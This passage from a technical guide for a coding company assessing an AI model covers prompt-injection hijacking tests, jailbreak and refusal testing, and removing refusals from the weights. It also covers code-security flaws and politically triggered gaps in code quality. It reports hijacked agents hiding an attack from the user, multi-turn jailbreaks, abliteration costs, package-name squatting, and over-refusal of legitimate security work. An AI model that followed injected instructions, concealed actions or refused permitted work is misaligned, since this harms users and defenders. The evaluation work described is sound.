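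In most scenarios, the agent also had to conceal the attack from the user in its final answer. For instance, an agent told to mark an urgent email as read also had to leave that email out of its summary. This requirement was sensible because few users read the full log of an agent's actions.

These rates don't predict how often real attacks would work. Participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they needed it to take, information real attackers usually lack. But the rates also include every failed draft by every beginner, which lowers them. Reviewers may find it more useful to look at the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack, which was 13 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

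CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the attack success rate and scores on a science benchmark, and with 13 models that correlation could easily be due to chance. So the coding company can't assume that a model with high benchmark scores is hard to hijack.

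### Which results carry over to another model

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

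A reviewer should begin with attacks that have worked on robust models, because if the model fails these, no further testing is needed to show that it is vulnerable. Passing attacks that have worked only on weak models is poor evidence of resistance. This limits the value of the 95 attacks that the organisers published, since they chose ones that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. The organisers offer testing against the full collection on request, which would give the company better evidence.

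Even the full collection of attacks goes out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition up to August 2026. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition work against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, yet their own attacker still succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of its scenarios.

Attacks carry over between models much better than their success rates do. The same collection of attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Success rates also vary with a model's settings. Attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time when it reasoned before acting and 35% when it did not. A published rate for an earlier version, or for the same version with other settings, can help a company choose which models to test but can't replace the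 test.

### How small rates accumulate

Low success rates add up when an agent meets hostile text many times. At a rate of *p* per exposure, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 200 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
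| 1% | 10% | 87% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

An exposure here counts only when the agent reads hostile text. Going by Nakibly and Babo's count, an agent that reads random public issues might never reach 200 exposures. An attacker targeting the company could reach that number in an afternoon by posting 200 hostile issues on a project the company's developers follow.

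The exposures also have to be independent, and repeats of one attack often aren't. If the 1% is an average over many attacks, of which one in a hundred always works and the rest never do, then showing the agent one randomly chosen attack 200 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Showing it 200 different attacks has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. CAISI's 25 repeated tries at each attacker's task fell somewhere between these extremes. The coding company should therefore record both how often each attack works when repeated and how many different attacks work at all.

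By the same formula, keeping the total risk over 200 independent exposures below 5% requires an attack success rate below about 0.026% per exposure. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that rate would take nearly 12,000 independent trials without a single success, all using attacks as good as the attacker's. Few companies will run that many, so it is more realistic to assume that some attack will eventually work and limit what the agent has permission to do.

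### Adapting the test to the developers' tools

An office test like HijackEval shows whether a model tends to follow instructions in emails, but the coding company's agent will mostly read code and issues. The company can keep the structure of the test and replace the contents:

| Part of the test | Office version | The coding company's version |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Simulated email, calendar and documents | A copy of a typical repository, with the agent software and tools that developers will use |
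| Legitimate task | Summarise today's appointments | Run the tests, set up a project or fix a reported bug |
| Attacker's task | Email a security code to a stranger | Send a planted key to a test server, run a script from that server or approve a bad code change |
| Place of insertion | Email, calendar event or document | Issue, pull request, code comment or a dependency's documentation |
| Evidence | Changes in the simulated workspace | Requests that reach the test server, changes in the repository and the log of commands |

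An attack's success rate can vary several-fold depending on the legitimate task the user gives the agent. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 on copies of 20 real repositories to which they had added malicious code. They planted a secret in each test environment and counted an attack as successful if the secret reached a fake server. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, 24.9% when the task was to set up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug.

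Running malicious code is related to hijacking but separate from it, because the agent could run the code as part of its normal task without obeying any hostile instruction. A coding agent faces both problems, and the same test environment can measure both. If the coding company tested only bug fixes, it would miss the riskiest task its developers request.

Zhu and colleagues also recorded how often the agent warned the user. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions increased warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the malicious code had run. A reviewer who scored only the agent's final message would have overestimated how well the rules worked.

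The test needs to use the same agent software as real use, since Zhu and colleagues found that attack rates varied substantially between agent programs and models. Where the hostile text is inserted also matters. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks through repository links succeeded in all four trials against four of the five models, and in two of four against Claude Opus 4.6. Four trials per model is very few, but coding agents routinely follow such links, so the company should include them in its tests.

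The test environment should contain only fake credentials and should reach only the test server, because if an attack succeeds, the agent will follow the instructions in the hostile text. Testers should insert that text in the raw form that the agent receives. If they copy it from the rendered GitHub page, they will lose any hidden comments, and the agent will pass without having received the instructions in them.

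## Testing refusals and what they are worth in-house

A refusal test, unlike a hijacking test, covers harmful requests from the user, such as an employee asking the coding company's model to write ransomware.

### How a refusal test works

The tester sends the model requests it should refuse, sends them again with a jailbreak added, and grades the answers. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 used 30 single-message requests about offensive hacking, covering planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and getting past security defences. Much security work has both legitimate and criminal uses, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model.

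CAISI used AI graders to decide whether the model had fully complied, and a second score to measure how many of the keywords expected in a useful answer were present. The second score matters because a jailbroken model may comply but give a vague answer. With GLM-5.2, the best jailbreak tended to reduce relevant detail. Keywords don't show that the instructions would work, so the score can still overstate the danger of a fluent wrong answer.

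GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious requests, even when they used the most effective jailbreak. It did less well on sensitive biology questions. It answered them less often than other Chinese models did, but more often and in more detail than the American models. As in the hijacking tests, the American models had their vendors' filters on, while GLM-5.2 had none.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, where an agent has up to 300 turns to build a working attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model never refused, and CAISI concludes that its safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request has no openly malicious framing, as in these tasks. An attacker can avoid such framing by leaving out the purpose. A reviewer who used only the 30 questions would have judged the model cautious and missed that it would help build an exploit.

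### Jailbreak results for other models

NIST's 2025 evaluation reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528, an older open-weight model, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Working for Cisco, which sells AI security products, Chang, Conley and colleagues tested eight open-weight models from American, Chinese and French developers (*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, 2025). They sent each model 1,024 single prompts from a private collection. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, attack the models in conversations that averaged five to ten turns, adjusting its messages to their replies. These attacks covered 96 malicious aims, with five strategies for each.

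| Model | Attack success, single prompt | Attack success, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average attack success rate was 13% for single prompts and 64% for conversations. A test that uses only single messages, like CAISI's 30 requests, would miss this weakness.

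The size of the gap is less certain. The two tests used different requests, which may account for some of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged the conversations it had conducted, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results may include false positives and negatives. They report 499 conversations across all the models, but testing 96 aims with five strategies each would take 480 conversations for one model, so it is unclear whether each model faced about 500 conversations or about 60. If it was 60, each rate could be off by roughly 10 percentage points either way.

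Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. The researchers ran the tests with Cisco's own product and recommend that organisations adopt products of this kind. They describe conversations as 2 to 10 times more effective than single prompts, but their own figures range from 1.7 to 8.5 times.

They attribute Gemma's low conversation rate to Google's emphasis on safety. That may be right, but this Gemma has only 1 billion parameters, and a model that small may also fail to give a harmful answer because it loses track of a long conversation.

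Later tests show closed models can fail too. In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, tried to get attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four services at first refused, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators then used common techniques to get past these safeguards and got a feasible plan from each service in less than 12 hours. GAO gives no success rate, so its findings can't be compared with the table. But they are a good reason not to assume that a vendor's API will stop a persistent user.

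### Removing refusals from the weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can get around its refusals without a jailbreak. A model learns to refuse during training, and an edit to the weights, known as abliteration, can remove most of that behaviour while leaving the rest of the model nearly intact. CAISI did not test any abliterated models, and it notes that its results therefore measure only how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts.

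In *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the House Homeland Security Committee warns that the safeguards on Z.ai's newest model can be removed for "a few thousand dollars in compute". The estimate probably comes from an Anthropic experiment described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026); Vonk (2026) summarises the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. Anthropic's researchers edited GLM-5.3 using about 2,200 hours of GPU time, which cost roughly $4,400. The original refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the edited copy refused 2% to 12% and scored no lower on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200. Other people posted modified versions online within days of the model's release.

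The researchers also asked GLM-5.3 to attack a critical system in a simulated world, 50 times with each of three methods. The model complied 64% of the time when they gave it a false cover story and 92% of the time when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning. The edited copy always complied. Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, only the cover story results can be compared directly, because API customers can't use the other two methods on Claude. Anthropic also sells models that compete with GLM-5.3.

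Refusals can't restrain the people who administer the coding company's servers, since they can replace the model with an edited copy. Refusals may still restrain employees who can only send the model prompts.

A refusal test can also help the reviewer check a stranger's fine-tuned or quantised copy of a model, whose hash won't match the original's. On 30 clearly harmful requests, the original GLM-5.3 should refuse about 27 or more, while a copy like Anthropic's should refuse about four or fewer. An afternoon of testing would be enough to show a difference that large.

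### Why refusals still matter inside a company

One reason to test refusals is that employees might misuse the model, for example by asking it for malware or for help copying customer records without being noticed. A refusal may deter someone acting on impulse, and together with access logging it can alert the security team. It will do much less against a determined employee, who can leave their purpose out of the request or use a model elsewhere whose refusals have been removed. Still, Vonk points out that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which that employee would have to rent if they couldn't use the company's servers.

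Chang and colleagues warn that jailbreaks could let people reach a company's proprietary information. Whether they can depends on what the surrounding software lets the model read. If the model can open only the files the user can already open, a jailbreak reveals nothing new. If it can open more than that, the company should fix the permissions, because some users will get the information without a jailbreak.

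Exposure to customers is a stronger reason to test refusals. Internal tools sometimes become part of a product, and then strangers can talk to the model for as long as they like. Cisco's conversation results matter much more in that setting than in a code editor. A company that plans a use like Airbnb's assistant for guests and hosts should test refusals about as thoroughly as the developer of a public chatbot would.

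A model may also produce sexual, abusive or discriminatory text at work. The company can check for this with a small set of ordinary requests, such as drafting feedback on a colleague's code or summarising job applications, and some that openly ask for abusive text. Jailbreaks matter less here, because an employee who works hard to make the model produce an insult is mainly a problem for their manager to handle.

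### The cost of refusing too much

Developers also need help with work that looks like an attack, such as reproducing security flaws, testing fixes and reading malicious code. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in describing the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and wants defenders to be able to scan their own code with its models. Baptista and Chen report that the company also offers Mythos, a version of Fable 5 without those safeguards, but only to organisations it has vetted.

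Excessive refusals can do damage in an emergency. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading models behind commercial APIs. The vendors' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, though they say such work would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials mentioned in the log inside the company.

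Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. This is only one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the problem would probably affect anyone who had to send a vendor that much hostile material. GLM-5.2's willingness to work on exploits counted against it in CAISI's test, but would help the coding company's security team.

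Models can also refuse harmless research questions. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 benign biology prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 five times each, and the model refused 55 of the 60 attempts (92%). Because the attempts repeat only 12 prompts, that rate is much less certain than it would be with 60 independent attempts.

By contrast, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) gave eight models laboratory procedures to reason about and modify. None of them, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2, refused in any of 1,490 attempts. The models and questions differed, so the two results don't conflict, but the coding company couldn't use either to determine how often a model will refuse the company's developers.

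A developer can make a model look very safe by training it to refuse almost everything. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models only on examples of refusing. In one category of requests, Gemma-3-12B-IT refused about 1% of both harmful and harmless requests before the training and 95.2% of both afterwards. A test with only harmful requests would have shown a great improvement, even though the model had become almost useless in that category.

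### Measuring both errors

A refusal test for internal use therefore needs to count harmful requests that the model answers and legitimate ones that it refuses. The coding company could build its test from these groups:

| Group | Example | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious requests | Write a program to steal colleagues' passwords | A useful answer |
| The same requests with jailbreaks, in single messages and in conversations | As above | A useful answer |
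| Security tasks with no stated purpose | Show that this flaw can be exploited | None; record what the model does |
| Legitimate security work | Explain what this suspicious script does | A refusal |
| Ordinary work with alarming words | Kill the child process if it hangs | A refusal |

The legitimate requests should come from the company's own work, with secrets removed, and its security staff should decide which requests the model ought to answer. A security task with no stated purpose has no single right response, because it could come from a defender or an attacker. The company has to decide who may use the model for such tasks.

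Graders should distinguish a refusal from an answer that is empty, broken or too vague to use. *BenchBench-Protocol* scored both refusals and misformatted answers as zero. GLM-5.2 misformatted 12.1% of its answers and refused none, so a reader who saw only the zeros could easily have mistaken its formatting errors for refusals. The company should also have a person check a sample of the automatic grades.

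The test needs the same standing instructions and settings as real use. When *RefusalBench* changed the framing of its prompts, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7%, while Claude Opus 4.7's rose only from 97.2% to 100%.

Small tests produce rough estimates. If a model usefully answers 3 of 30 malicious requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 3% to 26%. Narrowing that interval requires new questions rather than repeats of the same 30.

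Suppose that a strict model refuses 95% of malicious requests and 20% of legitimate security requests, while a looser one refuses 70% and 2%. If employees send 1,000 security requests a day and one of them is malicious, the strict model blocks about 200 legitimate requests a day and the looser one about 20. The strict model is the better choice only if

*m* × Δ*a* × *H* > (1 − *m*) × Δ*r* × *B*

where *m* is the share of requests that are malicious, Δ*a* is the extra share of malicious requests that the strict model refuses, and Δ*r* is the extra share of legitimate ones. *H* is the average harm that refusing a malicious request prevents, and *B* is the average cost of refusing a legitimate one. With these numbers, *H* has to be about 720 times *B*.

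*H* includes only harm that the refusal prevents, so it is small if the employee can rephrase the request or use another model. If blocking a legitimate request delays a developer by ten minutes, refusing a malicious one would have to prevent harm equivalent to about 120 hours of work. Some malicious requests could easily do that much damage, but most of the ones a refusal would stop probably would not, so the coding company has good reason to prefer the looser model for its security staff. If it later offers the model to customers, *m* and *H* could both be much higher, and the strict model might be the better choice.

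## Testing the code and answers the model produces

A model that resists hijacking and refuses the right requests can still write insecure code. A developer might ask for a login page and get one that works but has a security flaw, which then goes into the company's product even though no attacker touched the model. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) compares a login page written by Perplexity, which checked the user's password against a plain-text copy in the database, with one written by Amazon's CodeWhisperer, which stored only a hash. The two pages would look the same to a user, but anyone who stole the first page's database could read the passwords.

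Flaws like this are common in code from every developer's models. Veracode, which sells tools for finding such flaws, reports an average security pass rate of 56% across 11 models in *LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best at 68% and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max worst at 50%, but two other Chinese models, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5, beat several Western ones. In an October article, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that newer models have improved only slowly and puts Claude and GPT-6 at the top of the ranking.

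Asking a model for secure code helps only a little. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested five models on 50 requests, with and without an instruction to follow good security practice. The instruction lowered the average share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse with it. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that all ten models it tested wrote more vulnerable code as the prompts became less well specified. The coding company should therefore test with requests as brief and untidy as the ones its developers type.

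### How to score generated code

Static analysis is the cheapest method. A program reads the source code without running it and looks for patterns that often indicate a flaw, such as a database query built from a user's raw input. It can check thousands of files in minutes, but it raises false alarms and tends to miss flaws of omission, such as a missing permission check. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a comparison of four Chinese models and one American model, describes code that looked correct and secure but contained exploitable flaws that standard security scanners missed.

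Labels from static analysis can also be unreliable. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) cites a finding that the analyser used by CyberSecEval, a benchmark built from flawed open-source code, could reproduce fewer than a third of the flaws in the benchmark's samples.

Hidden security tests run the finished program and attack it in ways the model was never shown. Amplifying's *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (2026) ran 33 exploit tests on a web application that it had two coding agents build over six successive prompts. A successful exploit is hard to dispute, but a failed one shows only that this attack didn't work, and the tests miss any flaw that nobody wrote a test for.

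A program that does nothing passes every security test, so the CWEval benchmark uses separate tests to check whether each program works and whether it is secure. On CWEval, Sternfeld and colleagues found that 88% of the Python programs from Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's coding model, worked, but only 56% both worked and were secure. More than a third of the working programs were therefore insecure, and a company that ran only functional tests would have accepted them.

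Human reviewers can find the missing permission check, but they are slow and their judgements vary. The developer who asked for the code is a poor choice of reviewer. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security. The coding company could run static analysis on everything and exploit tests on the tasks that have them, then ask its security staff to read a random sample, including some programs that passed both.

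### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made software that an installer downloads by name from a public registry. Models sometimes invent package names. Booz Allen found six imports of nonexistent packages in one program that MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, wrote for an air-defence task.

When a model invents a package name, the installation usually fails. But on many registries anyone can claim an unused name, so an attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent could publish malware under one of them. An agent that installs packages without asking might then run the malware before a developer has read the code.

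The reviewer can extract every package name from the generated programs and look it up in the public registry. The reviewer can then measure the share of programs with at least one invented name, and how often the same invented name recurs when a request is repeated. Recurring names are dangerous because an attacker can predict them. The company's internal packages will also look invented, since they aren't in the public registry. A name that is in the registry may already belong to an attacker, so someone should also check any package the company has never used, particularly if it is new and has few downloads.

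### The paired-prompt method

An average flaw rate can hide that a model writes worse code for some customers than for others. Testers can check for this with a paired-prompt test, which repeats the same programming task but changes one detail that should make no difference.

1. Choose tasks like the company's own that have automatic security tests.
2. Write several versions of the model's standing instructions that differ in one phrase. One version might name a German bank as the customer and another an American bank.
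3. Add controls. Booz Allen used harmless customers such as a football fan club and a local restaurant. The reviewer should also include versions that name no customer and are merely reworded. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticises paired tests for assuming that any difference must come from the detail under study.
4. Sample every version many times, in random order and with the settings developers will use. A single answer shows only one of the many programs the model might have written.
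5. Score the programs with the customer's name removed, so that the name can't influence the grader. Count refusals and broken programs separately.
6. Compare the flaw rates within each task, then average the differences.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the reviewer can use the same shuffling test as for comparing API answers, but shuffle the customer labels among the programs for each task.

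The versions of a prompt must differ in only one detail. Some of Booz Allen's tests gave the model a longer background story that changed several details at once. The neutral engineer's story was two sentences long and didn't mention security, while the American engineer worked on classified systems for a defence contractor under named security standards. If the model writes different code for the two, testers can't tell whether nationality, sector or the security language caused the difference.

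Refusals can also skew the comparison. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, and it attributes the gap to refusals. If a model refuses the harder tasks for one customer but not for another, the remaining programs can't be compared fairly.

### How many samples a test needs

Suppose the model writes flawed code 20% of the time for an ordinary customer and 25% of the time for a particular one. The number of programs needed for each customer is

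*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two flaw rates. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, *z*₁ is 1.96. With 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, *z*₂ is 0.84. This gives

*n* = 2.8² × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

or about 1,100 programs per customer. Finding a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many. As with attack trials, repeats of one request add less than new ones, so 55 tasks with 20 samples each are much better than one task with 1,100.

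Trying many details creates another problem. With 20 harmless details and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64% if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of details. The stricter threshold then requires more samples to keep the same power:

| Details tried | Threshold for each | Programs per customer to detect 20% against 25% |
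|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,100 |
| 5 | 1% | 1,600 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 2,100 |
| 120 | 0.04% | 2,700 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, rather than the chance of any false alarm. Testers can use fewer samples by trying many details with a few hundred samples each, then remeasuring only the two or three largest gaps with new samples. The first round will miss small gaps, and its results should not count in the final figures, as when choosing the best of many attacks.

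### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known paired-prompt test is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the open weights of DeepSeek-R1 itself, so the filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of a one-line instruction saying who the code was for. It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model, or 250 for each version of the instruction.

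The share of vulnerable programs rose from 19% when no customer was named to 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this 43% relative increase as almost 50%. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

By the formula above, detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes about 410 programs per version, and CrowdStrike had 250. A simple test on those two rates gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, the chance of a gap at least that large if the customer made no difference. That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison, but with 120 versions compared against one baseline, about four should reach that *p*-value by chance. CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for multiple comparisons.

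The simple test also does not account for both versions using the same 50 tasks, and comparing the versions within each task might give a stronger result. CrowdStrike reports significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs as well as Tibet, and similar effects from several related phrases are more convincing than an effect from one.

The Tibet prompt also added two things at once, a sensitive type of system and a place. It would have been cleaner to compare an industrial control system in Tibet with one in the United States. CrowdStrike also tested Western models, but it gives their flaw rates only for prompts that didn't mention a customer, so the published figures can't show that those models are free of the effect.

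The scoring adds some uncertainty because an AI judge rated the programs, and it was 91% accurate on 85 replies that a person had also scored. Errors equally common for every customer would mostly shrink the gap. But if the judge was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet, it could have created the gap.

CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. Developers can at least see these refusals.

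### The Qwen3-Coder study

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, October 2026) reported a narrower test by Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models. Hirundo repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder-30B to build a web service where users sign up, log in and store a secret, changing only the phrase that named the customer. The model built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for two neutral prompts, one with no customer and one with a football fan club. Hirundo then attacked every running app with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted an app as hackable if at least one exploit worked.

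Luria's article leads with relative increases. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) gives the rates behind them:

| Flaw | Customer | Compared with | Gap in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable | US defence contractor, 70% | Chinese defence contractor, 59% | 11 | 19% |
| Hackable, with a security instruction in the prompt | US defence contractor, 74% | Neutral, 59% | 15 | 27% |
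| Any user can read everyone's secrets | Hong Kong democracy group, nearly half | Neutral, about a third | About 10 | 28% |

This design is better than CrowdStrike's in two ways. The study measured whether exploits worked, so it didn't need an AI judge, and its main comparison changed only the contractor's country. But it covers one model and one task, which Hirundo chose because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 tasks in a pilot. The result is therefore weak evidence about the average coding request.

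The evidence for the main gap is also fairly weak. A rough test on the rounded rates gives a *p*-value between 0.02 and 0.03, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for even three comparisons. The study would have needed about 290 apps per customer for 80% power. Hirundo offers its own modified version of the model as the fix. By 1 November, nobody seemed to have repeated the study independently.

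Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that even the apps for the Chinese contractor failed more than half the time, so anyone using this model's code needs other checks no matter who the customer is.

Booz Allen's larger headline figure is that Qwen3-Coder's code became 130% more vulnerable when the customer was the US government. This figure needs the same care because it is a relative change in a vulnerability score, not a share of programs. If the 1,016 scored runs were spread evenly, each combination of model and customer would have fewer than eight. The score didn't change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6.

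### What might cause the gaps

None of the three companies has evidence that a developer planted these flaws. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely, Booz Allen says it has no proof, and Hirundo says it can't tell from its study. This would also be an odd form of sabotage, because it adds only roughly ten points to a flaw rate that is already high for all models, and the saboteur wouldn't know which flaw a given program contained. But a developer could easily deny causing such a small increase, so it could still be intentional.

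CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that the worse code is a side effect of political training. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly elsewhere, which they call emergent misalignment. A model trained to treat Falun Gong as bad might write worse code when the name appears, even if nobody intended it. This explanation fits the refusals, but it is less obvious why such training would affect code for an American defence contractor.

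Hirundo retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove its political slant, and all three gaps stopped being statistically significant. Luria presents this as proof that the problem lies in the weights, which is unsurprising because any difference between answers from a locally run model with the same settings must involve the weights. To test the further claim that the political training was responsible, Hirundo would need to give a second copy the same amount of unrelated retraining. The retrained model still had one significant gap, between the US contractor and a neutral customer.

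Ordinary sensitivity to wording could explain part of the gaps, and it affects models from any country. Sternfeld and colleagues changed single characters in prompts for CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen3-Coder. In one case, a stray letter after "otherwise" made DeepSeek-Coder leave out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. Qwen3-Coder was the most robust of the three.

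Raw comparisons between countries can also mislead, because uneven sampling can produce differences. Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, ran 30.7 million programs from seven American and European models told to act as people of various countries, genders and occupations. Country seemed to matter most in 12 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. But when the researchers compared the results with shuffled labels, the typical country effect was no larger than expected by chance. They measured the form of the code and whether it worked, not its security, so their result doesn't refute the other studies.

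If the model were only sensitive to wording, flaw rates would rise for some customers and fall for others, with no political pattern. The published gaps mostly affect customers that Beijing dislikes, which is evidence for a side effect of training. But all three companies looked for that pattern, and they sell services that such findings help promote. A side effect mixed with ordinary prompt sensitivity seems the most likely explanation, and deliberate sabotage seems the least supported.

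The coding company can act before settling this. It can run a paired test with its own customers' names. Whatever the result, it can also leave those names out of the model's standing instructions when the task doesn't need them, though names in the code itself are harder to remove.

### Slanted and censored answers

Political slant is easier to measure in answers than in code. NIST reported in its 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models did. The ratio doesn't show how common such answers were.

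More recent models still have the problem. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes a test in which Qwen3.8-27B answered 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and an AI judge rated 98 of the answers (87%) as censored. Interpretic AI, which ran the test, publishes an uncensored version of the model. The article also cites a study of 145 political questions in which every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, so testing only in English may understate the slant.

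This hardly matters for most programming, because developers rarely ask a coding assistant about Tiananmen Square. It matters more when staff use the model to research markets, summarise news or translate documents about China. It can also affect security work. Booz Allen asked models to build a tool for detecting Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and a similar tool for a Russian group. It says the Chinese models always refused the China-related version of such tasks and accepted the Russian one, but its chart shows no refusal rate above 80%.

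The slant is hardest to notice when the model makes decisions that nobody reads. Some companies use small models to decide which requests a larger system may answer. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports that one such model from Perplexity, built on Qwen, rated requests about China as more worthy of restriction than comparable requests about other places, by 16 points on a 100-point scale. Hirundo published this result too, and it sells a remedy for this kind of bias. A company can check its own filter with the paired-prompt method by changing only the country in each request and comparing how often the filter blocks each version.

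## Hosting the model for developers

Suppose the coding company is satisfied with its test results and wants to put the model in its developers' editors. The tests covered one copy of the model, with particular settings, on isolated machines that held no real passwords. Once deployed, the model will read real source code and answer hundreds of people through several other programs, any of which can fail or change how the model behaves.

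The main official guide to this stage is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA (the US civilian cyber defence agency), the FBI and the cyber agencies of four allied countries. It is for organisations that run someone else's AI system on their own machines or in a private cloud, not for those that use a system another company hosts. It has almost nothing on agents, which agencies from the same five countries covered in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). The newer guide lists further reading from 2024 and earlier frameworks, and seems to add to the NSA guide rather than replace it. Both guides recommend practices without measuring how much each one helps, so the company has to use its own test results to decide which are urgent.

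### From quarantine to service

NSA advises organisations not to run an imported model in their ordinary systems straight away, but to inspect it in a separate secure zone first. The coding company's model would then pass through these stages:

| Stage | What the company checks | Who may change it | Earlier result it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | Files, triggers, hijacking, refusals and code | The reviewers | The identity of the download |
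| Internal registry | Signature, hashes and recorded settings | A reviewer, with a second person's approval | All test results for that exact copy |
| Serving software | Version, known flaws and launch settings | The team that runs the servers | The file check, including whether the model needs its own Python code |
| Model gateway | The user's identity, the model version and the standing instructions | The same team, with the security team's agreement | The refusal and code tests |
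| Developer tools | Permissions, credentials and network access | The security team; developers may only tighten the limits | The hijacking tests |

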